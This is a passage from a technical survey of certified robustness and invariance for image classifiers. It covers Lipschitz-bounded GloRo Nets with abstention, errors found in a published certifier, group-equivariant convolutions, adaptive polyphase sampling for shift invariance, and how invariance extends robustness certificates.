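The proofs for Law, LHC and HAR are global because they cover the whole normalised input domain, but those for ACAS Xu cover only part of it. Athavale and colleagues confined three of the network's five inputs to narrow intervals, one 0.08 wide and two 0.05 wide, and let the other two range from −0.5 to 0.5. This region comes from the standard benchmark for single-run properties and leaves out most situations in which an aircraft could use the network. ACAS Xu is also the network for which they found no input that reaches the confidence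 threshold.

### Would a rotated image fit this method?

Neither Fukuda and colleagues nor Athavale and colleagues tested rotations, but the property would not be difficult to state. Rotating an image x by a fixed angle gives Rx, where R is a fixed matrix, so both inputs are linear in the same unknown pixels. A zonotope can represent x, Rx and the difference Rx − x exactly, and SABRE's linear program could include the same equations in place of the limit on the distance. The 2024 definition by Athavale and colleagues already allows any condition that relates the two inputs. A range of angles would reintroduce the products of unknowns that VHAGaR could not handle, which the verifier would have to approximate.

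Rotation is an obstacle because the difference between the two inputs is no longer small. In a ten-degree turn, a pixel six places to the side of the centre moves by more than its own width. Its new brightness does not depend on its old one, and over all possible images the difference ranges from −1 to 1. An epsilon-ball proof covers only very small rotations. Keeping every pixel of a 28-by-28 image within 0.01 of its old value limits the turn to about 0.02 degrees.

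In the two-input network, the left-right flip swaps x1 and x2, so either input can change by up to 1. The sum x1 + x2 stays the same, and a verifier that keeps the shared variables computes that z1 does not change at all, whereas subtracting separate ranges would allow it to change by 2. For z2, the flip reverses the sign of the neuron's input, x1 − x2, which can therefore change by up to 2. The straight-line bound of Wang and colleagues then allows z2 to change by 2 as well, although z2 always lies between 0 and 1. Tracking the difference therefore gives a worse bound for z2 than subtracting separate ranges, so a well-designed verifier would use both methods.

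Tracking the difference can therefore help with neurons that respond almost identically to an image and its rotated copy, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce many such neurons in the early layers. For example, a neuron that detects a vertical edge at one position may respond strongly to the original image and not at all after a quarter-turn.

Comparing each neuron with a different one in the second run might work better. VHAGaR already does this for shifts. After a quarter-turn, however, the matching neuron would have to be at the rotated position and have rotated weights. An ordinary convolutional network has no such neuron unless training happened to produce one.

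## Globally robust networks: a Lipschitz bound and the option to abstain

VHAGaR searches for the margin above which no image changes class. For small pixel changes, a safe margin can instead be calculated by multiplying a Lipschitz constant K by the size of the change, ε. If the difference between two scores changes by at most K times the distance between the inputs, a change of size ε cannot reverse a margin greater than K·ε. For an ordinary network, K·ε is far too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues therefore train a network, which they call a GloRo Net (short for "globally robust"), to keep K small and to abstain whenever the margin is K·ε or less. Its guarantee covers every possible input by construction, without any search.

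The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Most of the verifiers described so far instead use the largest change in any one pixel. The usual ε for small colour photographs is 36/255. With this ε, one of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by 36 levels out of 255, or all of them can change by about two thirds of a level.

### Multiplying the layers

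A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The matrix's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, so if two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs are at most d times the spectral norm apart. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is 1. The product of all the layers' factors is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

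In the two-input network, the hidden layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Their squares add up to 2·(x1² + x2²), so the layer stretches every vector by a factor of exactly √2. The output layer adds z1 and z2, which stretches a change by a factor of at most √2. Multiplying the two factors gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant because y = 2·x1 wherever x1 exceeds x2.

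The product usually overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, because successive layers rarely stretch inputs most in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product is 4, although the two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) write in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that accurate methods often rely on semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices and scale poorly to large networks.

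Leino and colleagues keep the simple product and rely on training to make it small and fairly tight. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the product was more than ten million. For their own network, it was 15.8. A search for the steepest change in that network's scores found 11.0, so the true constant lies between the two.

Certification needs a Lipschitz constant for the difference between two classes' scores. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) multiplies together the norms of all layers except the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows in the last layer.

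### The score for abstaining

Let j be the class with the highest score, and let K_ij be a Lipschitz constant for s_j − s_i. The abstain output ⊥ gets the score

s_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (s_i + ε·K_ij).

The network outputs class j only if s_j exceeds s_⊥, which means that s_j exceeds the score of every other class i by more than ε·K_ij. Otherwise it abstains.

Now suppose that x receives class A and x′ receives class B. Let D = s_A − s_B, with Lipschitz constant K. Then

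- D(x) > K·ε and D(x′) < −K·ε, because the network abstained on neither;
- D therefore differs by more than 2·K·ε between the two inputs;
- D can differ by at most K·‖x − x′‖, so ‖x − x′‖ > 2ε.

Two inputs within ε of each other therefore cannot receive different classes unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The proof covers twice the distance needed, so Leino and colleagues use ε/2 in the formula for s_⊥ when they want global robustness at ε.

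If K = 2 and ε = 0.5, the network answers only when its margin is above 1. An input with scores of 3.2 for A and 1.9 for B has a margin of 1.3, so it receives A. Within a distance of 0.5, the margin can fall by at most 1, to 0.3, so any input that close receives either A or ⊥. An input that receives B must be more than 1.15 away.

The guarantee can make a network abstain on most inputs. The two-input classifier, where B always scores 1.5, also has K = 2. With ε = 0.5, the required margin is 1. A's margin is never more than 0.5, so the classifier never returns A, and it returns B only where y is below 0.5. It abstains on 91% of the unit square. With ε = 0.05, the required margin is 0.1, and it abstains on 12.5%.

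Training has to make the margins large relative to the bound K. Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as a class that is never the right label, so ordinary training penalises both wrong answers and correct answers with too small a lead. A steep slope anywhere in the input space can raise K, and therefore the score of ⊥ for every image, so training also discourages unnecessary steepness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that without such training, a network with a known constant gives correct certificates with radii close to zero.

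### Certifying each input when it arrives

Certifying each input as it arrives avoids relying on a test set, but an ordinary verifier would usually take too long. A GloRo Net makes this practical because K is fixed once training ends, so each new input needs only one run of the network and a few comparisons. Leino and colleagues certified predictions for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. A method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image took 5.8 seconds, and one based on linear relaxations took about 42 minutes.

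The guarantee holds for any input, including noise and photographs unlike any in the training data, but it does not limit how often the network abstains. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks by this method and reported how many test images they could certify. The following breakdown is based on their results.

| Test set | ε | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
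| MNIST | 0.3 | 4.3% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 16.4% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 53.9% | 36.0% | 10.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network was small and far from the best available. The wrong answers in the last column are also certified. All these rates come from standard test sets, and a new camera or different lighting could make abstentions much more common. An operator can at least count abstentions during use, since counting them doesn't require knowing the right labels.

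The certificates also depend on software that computes K correctly. Tobler and colleagues found errors in the code that Leino and colleagues had published. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly affects the true Lipschitz constant. The code then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. This happened because the code added a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero, and that number mattered once the weights were small enough.

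The method itself also had a flaw. The code estimated each spectral norm with the *power method*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. This approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and overstates the certified robustness. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the norm from above, used exact fractions, and checked the code with a program verifier. For their CIFAR-10 network, computing K took 19 hours but was needed only once, and each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify. The safe bounds reduced the share of certified images by at most 0.3 percentage points. Their proof still assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, so the rounding problem described earlier remains for the network itself.

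### Whether a local bound would do better

A global Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest part of the function, even when the input being checked is in a flatter region. In the two-input classifier, (0, 0.75) belongs to B with a margin of 0.75. At ε = 0.5 the global constant requires a margin above 1, so the classifier abstains. But every input within 0.5 of this one has x2 greater than x1, where the output is x1 + x2 and the constant is only √2. A local bound would therefore require a margin above only 0.71 and would certify the prediction.

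Leino and colleagues nevertheless prove that local bounds do not raise the best certified accuracy a network can achieve on a given dataset. If local bounds certify some network's predictions on a finite set of points, then points with different predicted classes must be more than 2ε apart. A new classifier can therefore give every input the class of the nearest point in the set. With two classes, its score can be the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by d changes this score by at most d, so the global constant is 1. Every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies all of them.

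The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. The classifier memorises a finite set, and the proof doesn't establish how accurate it is on other inputs or whether training would find a network like it. We would also have to compute a tight enough bound on its Lipschitz constant. For any number of training examples, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can reliably learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust from that many examples.

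The evidence is mixed on whether global bounds are too loose in practice. Huang, Zhang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) that they often are, and that they restrict the network too much. They compute a tighter local bound by leaving out the neurons whose output is constant near the given input. Leino and colleagues, however, certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images with a global bound, while an earlier method certified 51.3% with local ones. Their network was still much flatter around typical test images than its global bound of 15.8 allowed. The steepest slope they found near each image averaged 3.7.

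### From 58% to 82% on CIFAR-10

The 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy (the same measure as the verified-robust accuracy defined earlier) of 95.7% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, 62.8% on MNIST at ε = 1.58, and 22.4% on TinyImageNet at ε = 36/255.

Most later networks fix the constant in advance by using layers whose spectral norm is at most 1, so the product is at most 1 however many layers there are. Many of these layers use *orthogonal* matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the bound loses little tightness from one layer to the next. Lai and colleagues found a way to construct such layers with less computation and used it in BRONet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) adjusts orthogonal matrices directly during training and replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions.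 These changes made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

| Network | Year | Dataset | ε | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 2 million | no | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BRONet | 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
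| BRONet | 2025 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from adding generated images to the training set. Without them, BRONet reached 70.6% and a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 73.2%. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

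The last two columns also give bounds on how often such a network would abstain if it answered only when its prediction was certified. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 81.7% are both correctly classified and certified as robust, so it would abstain on between 11.0% and 18.3% of the images. On ImageNet at the same ε, the range is 15.8% to 58.8%.

The main competitor is *randomized smoothing*, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it alongside Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for Euclidean distance. Randomized smoothing works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it can take 100,000 runs for one input. In the 2021 comparison, it took more than ten hours to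 certify the CIFAR-10 test set.

Lipschitz networks still lag behind the architectures in common use. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights they apply to the input also depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also warn that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final check.

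### How far a line moves when it shifts by one pixel

None of this amounts to rotation or translation invariance, because a small movement can be a very large change in pixel distance. Take a black image with a vertical white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, and shift it one pixel to the right. Twenty pixels change from 1 to 0 and another twenty from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is

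√(20·1² + 20·1²) = √40 ≈ 6.3.

This is 4 times the larger radius that Leino and colleagues used for MNIST and 45 times the standard radius of 36/255. To guarantee that the line keeps its class after the shift, a network would need a margin 45 times as large as the one needed for certification at 36/255.

With bilinear interpolation, a sideways shift by a fraction t of a pixel moves the image a distance of 6.3·t, so a radius of 1.58 covers a shift of a quarter of a pixel, and 36/255 covers about a fiftieth. If the line instead rotates about its midpoint, each pixel moves sideways in proportion to its distance from the midpoint. A radius of 1.58 then covers a rotation of about 2.5 degrees, and 36/255 covers about 0.2 degrees. Super-DeepG certified most of its MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

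Increasing ε to 6.3 would be a poor remedy. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5, so the blank image is closer to the original than the shifted line is. A network robust enough to cover the shift would have to give the line and the blank image the same class, or abstain on one of them.

A different distance would avoid this problem. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate does not depend on measuring distance between pixels, and that other researchers have certified text classifiers using the number of edits between two texts as the distance. If an image and its rotated copies counted as being at distance zero, a Lipschitz condition with any finite K would require them all to have identical scores, so the network would already have to be exactly invariant to rotation.

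## Building the invariance into the architecture

A verifier such as VHAGaR takes a finished network and searches for images that violate a property. A designer can instead build a network whose architecture guarantees that an image and its rotated copy receive the same scores, so no search is needed. The proof of this guarantee takes a few lines of algebra, holds for every image and any weights, and is no harder for a large network than for a small one.

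### Averaging over the four quarter-turns

Let f(x) be the class scores that some network gives to an image x, and let R be a clockwise quarter-turn. Define a new classifier g by

g(x) = ¼·[f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)],

where R² means two quarter-turns. For the turned image,

g(Rx) = ¼·[f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x) + f(R⁴x)].

Four quarter-turns restore the image, so f(R⁴x) = f(x) and the sums for g(x) and g(Rx) contain the same four terms. Therefore g(Rx) = g(x) for every image x and any network f, apart from rounding errors. Each prediction takes four runs of the original network.

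A left-right flip needs only two runs. The two-input network from the first section has the output x1 + max(x1, x2), and averaging it with the output for the mirror image gives

½·(x1 + x2) + max(x1, x2).

The original network put the image (0.8, 0.2) and its mirror image in different classes. The averaged network gives both a score of 1.3 and puts them in class B. It always assigns an image and its mirror image to the same class, whatever the margin.

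Averaging does not rule out any useful invariant classifier. Yarotsky (2018), in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*, proves that averaged networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs. Suppose an ordinary network is within ε of the ideal score on every image in the set and on all its turned copies. The ideal score is the same for all four copies, so each term of the average is within ε of it, and so is the average.

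A network can also keep the four results separate. Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Equivarification*, run the same layers on four turned copies of an image and list the results in order. Giving the input a quarter-turn moves every entry one place along the list, so the network is equivariant. Their digit classifier has 40 outputs, one for each combination of digit and quarter-turn, and ignoring the angle makes it invariant. They trained it only on upright digits, and it identified both the digit and the angle correctly for 96.8% of randomly turned test digits.

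For larger groups, averaging takes too many runs. Zhang (2019) points out in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* that a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 wrap-around shifts, so averaging over all of them multiplies the computation by 1,024.

### Convolution and its extension to quarter-turns

Convolution handles all the wrap-around shifts in a single run. When a row of pixels moves one place to the right, the list of outputs from a convolutional layer moves with it, provided that neighbouring windows are one pixel apart. VHAGaR already uses this property, which also holds at the edges if the right end of the row joins its left end. Further convolutional layers pass the shift on in the same way. *Global pooling* then replaces the list with its sum, average or maximum, none of which depends on the order of the entries, so the final scores are the same for every shift.

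Rotation needs more than this, because an ordinary convolutional layer applies its weights in only one orientation. A *filter*, the set of weights that a layer applies at every position, may respond to vertical edges but miss them after a quarter-turn makes them horizontal. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) solves this by applying each filter in all four orientations.

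A filter can subtract the bottom row of a 2-by-2 image from the top row. Its three rotated versions compute right minus left, bottom minus top, and left minus right. For an image with a white top row and a black bottom row, the four responses are (2, 0, −2, 0). A clockwise quarter-turn makes the right column white, and the responses become (0, 2, 0, −2). The same numbers have moved one place along, so the largest is still 2.

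On a larger image, the layer computes a response for every combination of position and orientation, that is, for every member g of the group of shifts and quarter-turns. The next layer receives a value f(h) for each member h and applies weights ψ:

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_h f(h)·ψ(g⁻¹h).

Here g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g. Transforming the input by a member u of the group replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). If we rename the summation variable, the response at g becomes

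Σ_h f(h)·ψ(g⁻¹uh),

which is the old response at u⁻¹g. The layer therefore produces the same responses as before in different places. We can rename the variable because combining u with every member of a group gives the whole group again. The proof for averaging relies on the same fact.

These layers are called *group convolutions*. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), they are the only linear layers with this property. ReLUs preserve it because they act on each number separately. Pooling over all positions and orientations at the end makes the scores invariant. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes such a network for tissue images, with a final layer that pools over the four orientations.

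Pooling over orientations after every layer would also give an invariant network, but it would discard useful information. A later layer could detect two edges in an image but not tell whether they are parallel or at right angles. Cohen and Welling therefore keep the orientations separate until the end. Their networks had an error rate of 2.28% on rotated MNIST digits and 4.19% on CIFAR-10, the best results at the time.

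### Turning each image to a standard pose

Another approach is to put every input in a standard pose and then run an ordinary network once. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, define a *canonical map* as a function that sends all members of an orbit to one chosen member. Applying the map and then any network gives an invariant result, because the network receives the same input for the whole orbit. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic Symmetries and Invariant Neural Networks*, base a general theory on a related idea, the *maximal invariant*. This quantity is the same for all members of an orbit and different for different orbits, so it keeps everything an invariant classifier could use.

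For a 2-by-2 image, the rule might be to rotate the image until its brightest pixel is at the top left, with some way of settling ties. The image (0.51, 0.50 / 0, 0) is already in its standard pose. The image (0.50, 0.51 / 0, 0) has its brightest pixel at the top right, so its standard pose is (0.51, 0 / 0.50, 0). The two images differ by at most 0.01 in any pixel, but their standard poses differ by 0.50 in two pixels, so the network may well assign them to different classes.

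No choice of rule avoids such jumps. If the image (1, 0 / 0, 0) fades gradually into (0, 1 / 0, 0) and then into (0, 0 / 0, 1), the last image is a half-turned copy of the first. Both must have the same standard pose, so the rule must turn them by different amounts. The amount of turning therefore has to change somewhere along the fade. No image along the fade looks the same after a quarter-turn or a half-turn, so the standard pose jumps where the amount changes.

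The averaged network has no such jumps if the original network has none. It also keeps the original's Lipschitz bound. If each score of f changes by at most K times the Euclidean distance between two images, so does the average of the four scores, because turning both images by the same quarter-turn does not change the distance between them. A GloRo Net averaged over quarter-turns would therefore be exactly invariant to them and keep its guarantee against small pixel changes.

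Some systems combine a standard pose with averaging. Schuchardt and Günnemann use classifiers for point clouds that first move the centre of the points to the origin, then align the directions in which the points are most spread out with the axes. Each direction can point either way along its axis, so the classifier averages its scores over all the resulting poses. The scores can still jump when an object is almost equally wide in two directions, because a small change can swap the axes those directions are aligned with.

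### A one-step shift with stride 2

Most convolutional networks do not satisfy the assumptions of the proof for shifts. To save computation, they move the window by two or more pixels at a time in some layers. The size of this step is the *stride*, and a stride of 2 halves the number of outputs in each direction.

Zhang illustrates the problem with a row of eight pixels and a layer that takes the maximum of each pair:

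- (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 0, 1);
- after a wrap-around shift of one step, (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) gives (1, 1, 1, 1).

The average output rises from 0.5 to 1. If a classifier assigns the row to one class when the average is above 0.75 and to another otherwise, its answer changes. A shift of two steps would only have moved the outputs by one place.

Stacking several such layers makes exact invariance rarer still. In the image classifier *InceptionResNetV2*, the strides multiply to 60 in each direction, so the proof covers only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018) made this calculation in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* and also measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a prediction.

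They tested six ready-made ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen images and altered each image by one pixel in four ways:

- they cut a square from the photograph and moved the square diagonally by one pixel;
- they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel;
- they did the same with a background that continued the colours of the photograph;
- they left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

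People could not see the difference between the two images. For one version of ResNet50, moving the square changed the predicted class in 14% of cases, and moving the photograph on a black background changed it in 29%. For a version from another software library, the rates were 6% and 20%. Azulay and Weiss applied the same small change to every image without searching for a harmful one, so these are not worst-case rates.

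Strides can also break invariance to quarter-turns. In a row of eight pixels, a layer with stride 2 may sample the pixels at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. A half-turn moves those pixels to positions 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the layer samples the other four pixels instead. A group-equivariant network therefore needs image sizes and strides for which rotations map the sampled positions onto each other.

### Repairing the stride

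Using a stride of 1 throughout solves the problem but takes much more computation. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It was exactly invariant and about as accurate (around 80%) as a similar network with larger strides. They considered this impractical for larger images. Zhang estimated that removing the strides from a standard network multiplies the computation in its later layers by 4 to 256.

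Zhang proposed blurring the values before discarding any of them. In the eight-pixel example, the layer first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, with stride 1. It then blurs the result with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and keeps every second value. The outputs are now (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) before the shift and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) after it. Both add up to 3, so global sum pooling would give the same result in both cases.

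A later ReLU can undo this repair. If the next neuron subtracts 0.8 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first list becomes (0, 0.2, 0, 0.2) and the second becomes all zeros. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example and show that, in principle, no choice of blur removes the problem. The network's invariance then depends on its trained weights.

In practice, blurring helped a little. Zhang measured *consistency*, how often a network gives the same class to two randomly shifted versions of an image. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the strongest blur tested raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. It also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring removes information. When Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on small photographs with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions.

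Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, removed the cause instead. With stride 2, a layer can keep the values at either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered positions of a row. A one-step shift swaps these two sets, so an ordinary layer, which always keeps the odd-numbered positions, keeps the other set after the shift. Their *adaptive polyphase sampling* keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares. In the example, the sets are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the layer keeps the second one both before and after the shift. An image has four such sets because the stride applies in two directions.

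The next table gives the consistency of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, under each method. In the first two rows, both the shifts and the layers wrap around at the edges. In the last row, the layers treat everything outside the image as zero, and a shift pushes part of the image out of the frame.

| Test | Ordinary | Blur | Adaptive sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrap-around | 90.88% | 98.19% | 100% | 100% |
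| ImageNet, wrap-around | 80.39% | 87.88% | 100% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary borders | 90.81% | 95.13% | 95.12% | 96.25% |

Adaptive sampling also raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The networks were perfectly consistent even before training, as expected if the invariance comes from the architecture.

The second row is 99.98% rather than 100% because the proof does not cover ties. For ten of the 50,000 images, two of the sets had exactly the same sum of squares, and the layer did not always choose the same one. For example, the row (1, 0.6, 0, 0.8) has the sets (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have a sum of squares of 1. If the layer settles ties by keeping the odd-numbered positions, it keeps (1, 0), which adds up to 1. After a one-step shift, the row is (0.8, 1, 0.6, 0), and the layer keeps (0.8, 0.6), which adds up to 1.4.

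Chaman and Dokmanić note that ties have probability zero if brightness varies continuously. That is enough for most purposes, but a property that must hold for every image must also hold for images with ties. Adaptive sampling is also a way of choosing a standard pose, and it has the same weakness. Near a tie, a tiny change in one pixel makes the layer keep a completely different set of values, so the scores can jump.

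*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed sum of squares with a selection rule trained together with the rest of the network. For tasks such as outlining an object, the output has to move with the input. Adaptive sampling alone does not ensure this, because the position of its output depends on which set it chose. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) addresses this with a matching layer that restores the original resolution.

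### Borders and interpolation

Ordinary borders undo much of the benefit of adaptive sampling, as the last row of the table shows. When an image moves within its frame, some pixels leave on one side and others enter on the opposite side. The first layer's outputs therefore differ near the edges, and each further layer spreads the difference inward. A wide enough margin of zeros around the image prevents this as long as the object stays inside the frame, but takes more memory and computation. No architecture can remove the problem for all images, because a classifier that is exactly invariant to black-filled shifts must assign every image to the same class.

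For rotation, the corresponding obstacle is interpolation. Suppose a designer averages a network's scores over eight turns of the image, 45 degrees apart. Let T_k be the operation that turns an image by k times 45 degrees and interpolates. Extending the quarter-turn proof to this case would require T_1 applied twice to equal T_2, but on a pixel grid two interpolated turns blur the image more than one. The averages for x and T_1x therefore contain different terms and need not be equal. Using smaller angles does not remove the problem. On a square grid of pixels, quarter-turns and flips are the only rotations and reflections for which these proofs are exact.

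Point clouds do not have this difficulty because they have no grid. A rotation changes each point's coordinates by an exact formula, and two successive rotations equal a single rotation, apart from rounding errors. This is one reason the theory of invariant networks has been easier to apply to molecules and laser scans than to photographs.

*Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern image classifiers are still not robust to small, realistic image transformations. This is consistent with the GeoRobust results described earlier.

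### From one certificate to a whole orbit

A proof of invariance can extend a local certificate. Suppose that a classifier f is invariant under a group, and that a verifier has proved that f gives class y to every input in some region B. If a transformation t moves another input x′ into B, then

f(x′) = f(t(x′)) = y.

The first equality holds by invariance and the second by the certificate. The certificate therefore covers every input that some member of the group can move into B, however far that input is from the original. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove this for any group and any kind of certificate.

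If an image classifier is invariant to quarter-turns, a certificate for an epsilon-ball around one image also covers the balls around its three turned copies. A certificate for a range of angles benefits more from the invariance. A quarter-turn maps the pixel grid onto itself, so turning an image by 100 degrees gives exactly the same result as turning it by 10 degrees and then by 90, even with interpolation. If Super-DeepG certified such a classifier on one image from −30 to 30 degrees, the certificate would cover 240 of the 360 degrees, and a certificate from −45 to 45 degrees would cover the full circle.

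Schuchardt and Günnemann applied randomized smoothing to point clouds. They first had to show that smoothing preserves the invariance, which it does because the noise they add to each point is equally likely in every direction. Rotating the noisy copies therefore gives the same distribution as adding noise to the rotated points.

An ordinary smoothing certificate covers every point cloud within a distance r of the original. If the classifier is invariant to translation, the certificate can ignore any movement that all the points share. We subtract the average displacement from each point's displacement and check whether the remaining displacement is smaller than r. If the classifier is invariant to rotation, we first find the rotation that brings the altered cloud closest to the original, then measure the distance.

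They tested this on handwritten digits, represented as points in a plane, and on three-dimensional models of objects. They displaced the points randomly by a total distance of 0.1, rotated the result by up to 10 degrees, and checked how often a certificate still covered it. With the ordinary certificate, the rate fell almost to zero at 2 degrees. A 2-degree rotation moves a typical digit in this dataset by about 0.37, nearly four times the random displacement. With the extended certificate, the rate hardly changed with the angle. All these certificates hold with a probability of 99.9%.

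Schuchardt and Günnemann derived the best possible certificate that uses the invariance within the smoothing calculation itself. It is identical to the simple extension for translation and strictly stronger in theory for rotation, but in tests with rotated point clouds it certified no examples that the simple extension had missed.

### Built-in or learned invariance

The alternative to all these designs is *data augmentation*, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of its training images. Researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry is worth the extra design work and computation when augmentation is so simple.

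*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments for building symmetry into a network. The network has fewer possibilities to search through in training, so it may need fewer examples. It can also reuse one edge filter in every orientation, while an ordinary network has to learn a separate filter for each. The paper cites texture-recognition experiments in which a rotation-invariant network trained on little data did better than ordinary networks trained on rotated copies. It also cites a 2025 study in which networks without built-in symmetry performed worse when they had seen only parts of the orbits in training.

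Augmentation works with any architecture and with changes that do not form a group, such as cropping a photograph or bending a digit slightly. It can also teach a limited invariance, so that a digit classifier tolerates a small tilt but still distinguishes a 6 from a 9. King and colleagues give another example, predicting whether a tropical cyclone will strengthen rapidly. A storm's movement makes it asymmetric, so its orientation is informative, and a fully rotation-invariant network would discard that information.

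As a compromise, their own design pools over a limited range of transformations, so that small rotations have little effect but large ones can still matter. They prove limits on how much a small transformation can change individual features inside the network. These limits do not cover the predicted class, so they are not a robustness certificate. In synthetic tests with little training data, the design did better than convolutional networks trained with augmentation.

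On ordinary test images, augmentation can come close to built-in invariance. Zhang found that training VGG, an older image classifier, on shifted copies of CIFAR-10 images raised its consistency from 88.1% to 96.6%, and combining this with a strong blur gave 98.8%. Chaman and Dokmanić found that a network trained on shifted copies classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.0% for a network with adaptive sampling. Anyone interested only in accuracy on such images would have little reason to change the architecture.

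The difference appears on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the test photographs upside down, the consistency of the network trained on shifted copies fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. The network with adaptive sampling remained 100% consistent, although its accuracy on these photographs was only 44.8%. Azulay and Weiss found the same pattern on ImageNet. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for photographs that closely resembled the training images, but it changed the prediction almost 30% of the time for the least typical photographs. They explain that the training objective rewards invariance only on the training images, which mostly show an object of a standard size near the centre.

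*Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) argues that these networks can learn to be invariant. A broader training set should bring them closer to invariance, since fewer images would be unfamiliar. But Azulay and Weiss suggested that guaranteeing invariance for every input could make a network less accurate. If nearly all photographs have the object in the centre, its position is useful information that the network would have to ignore.

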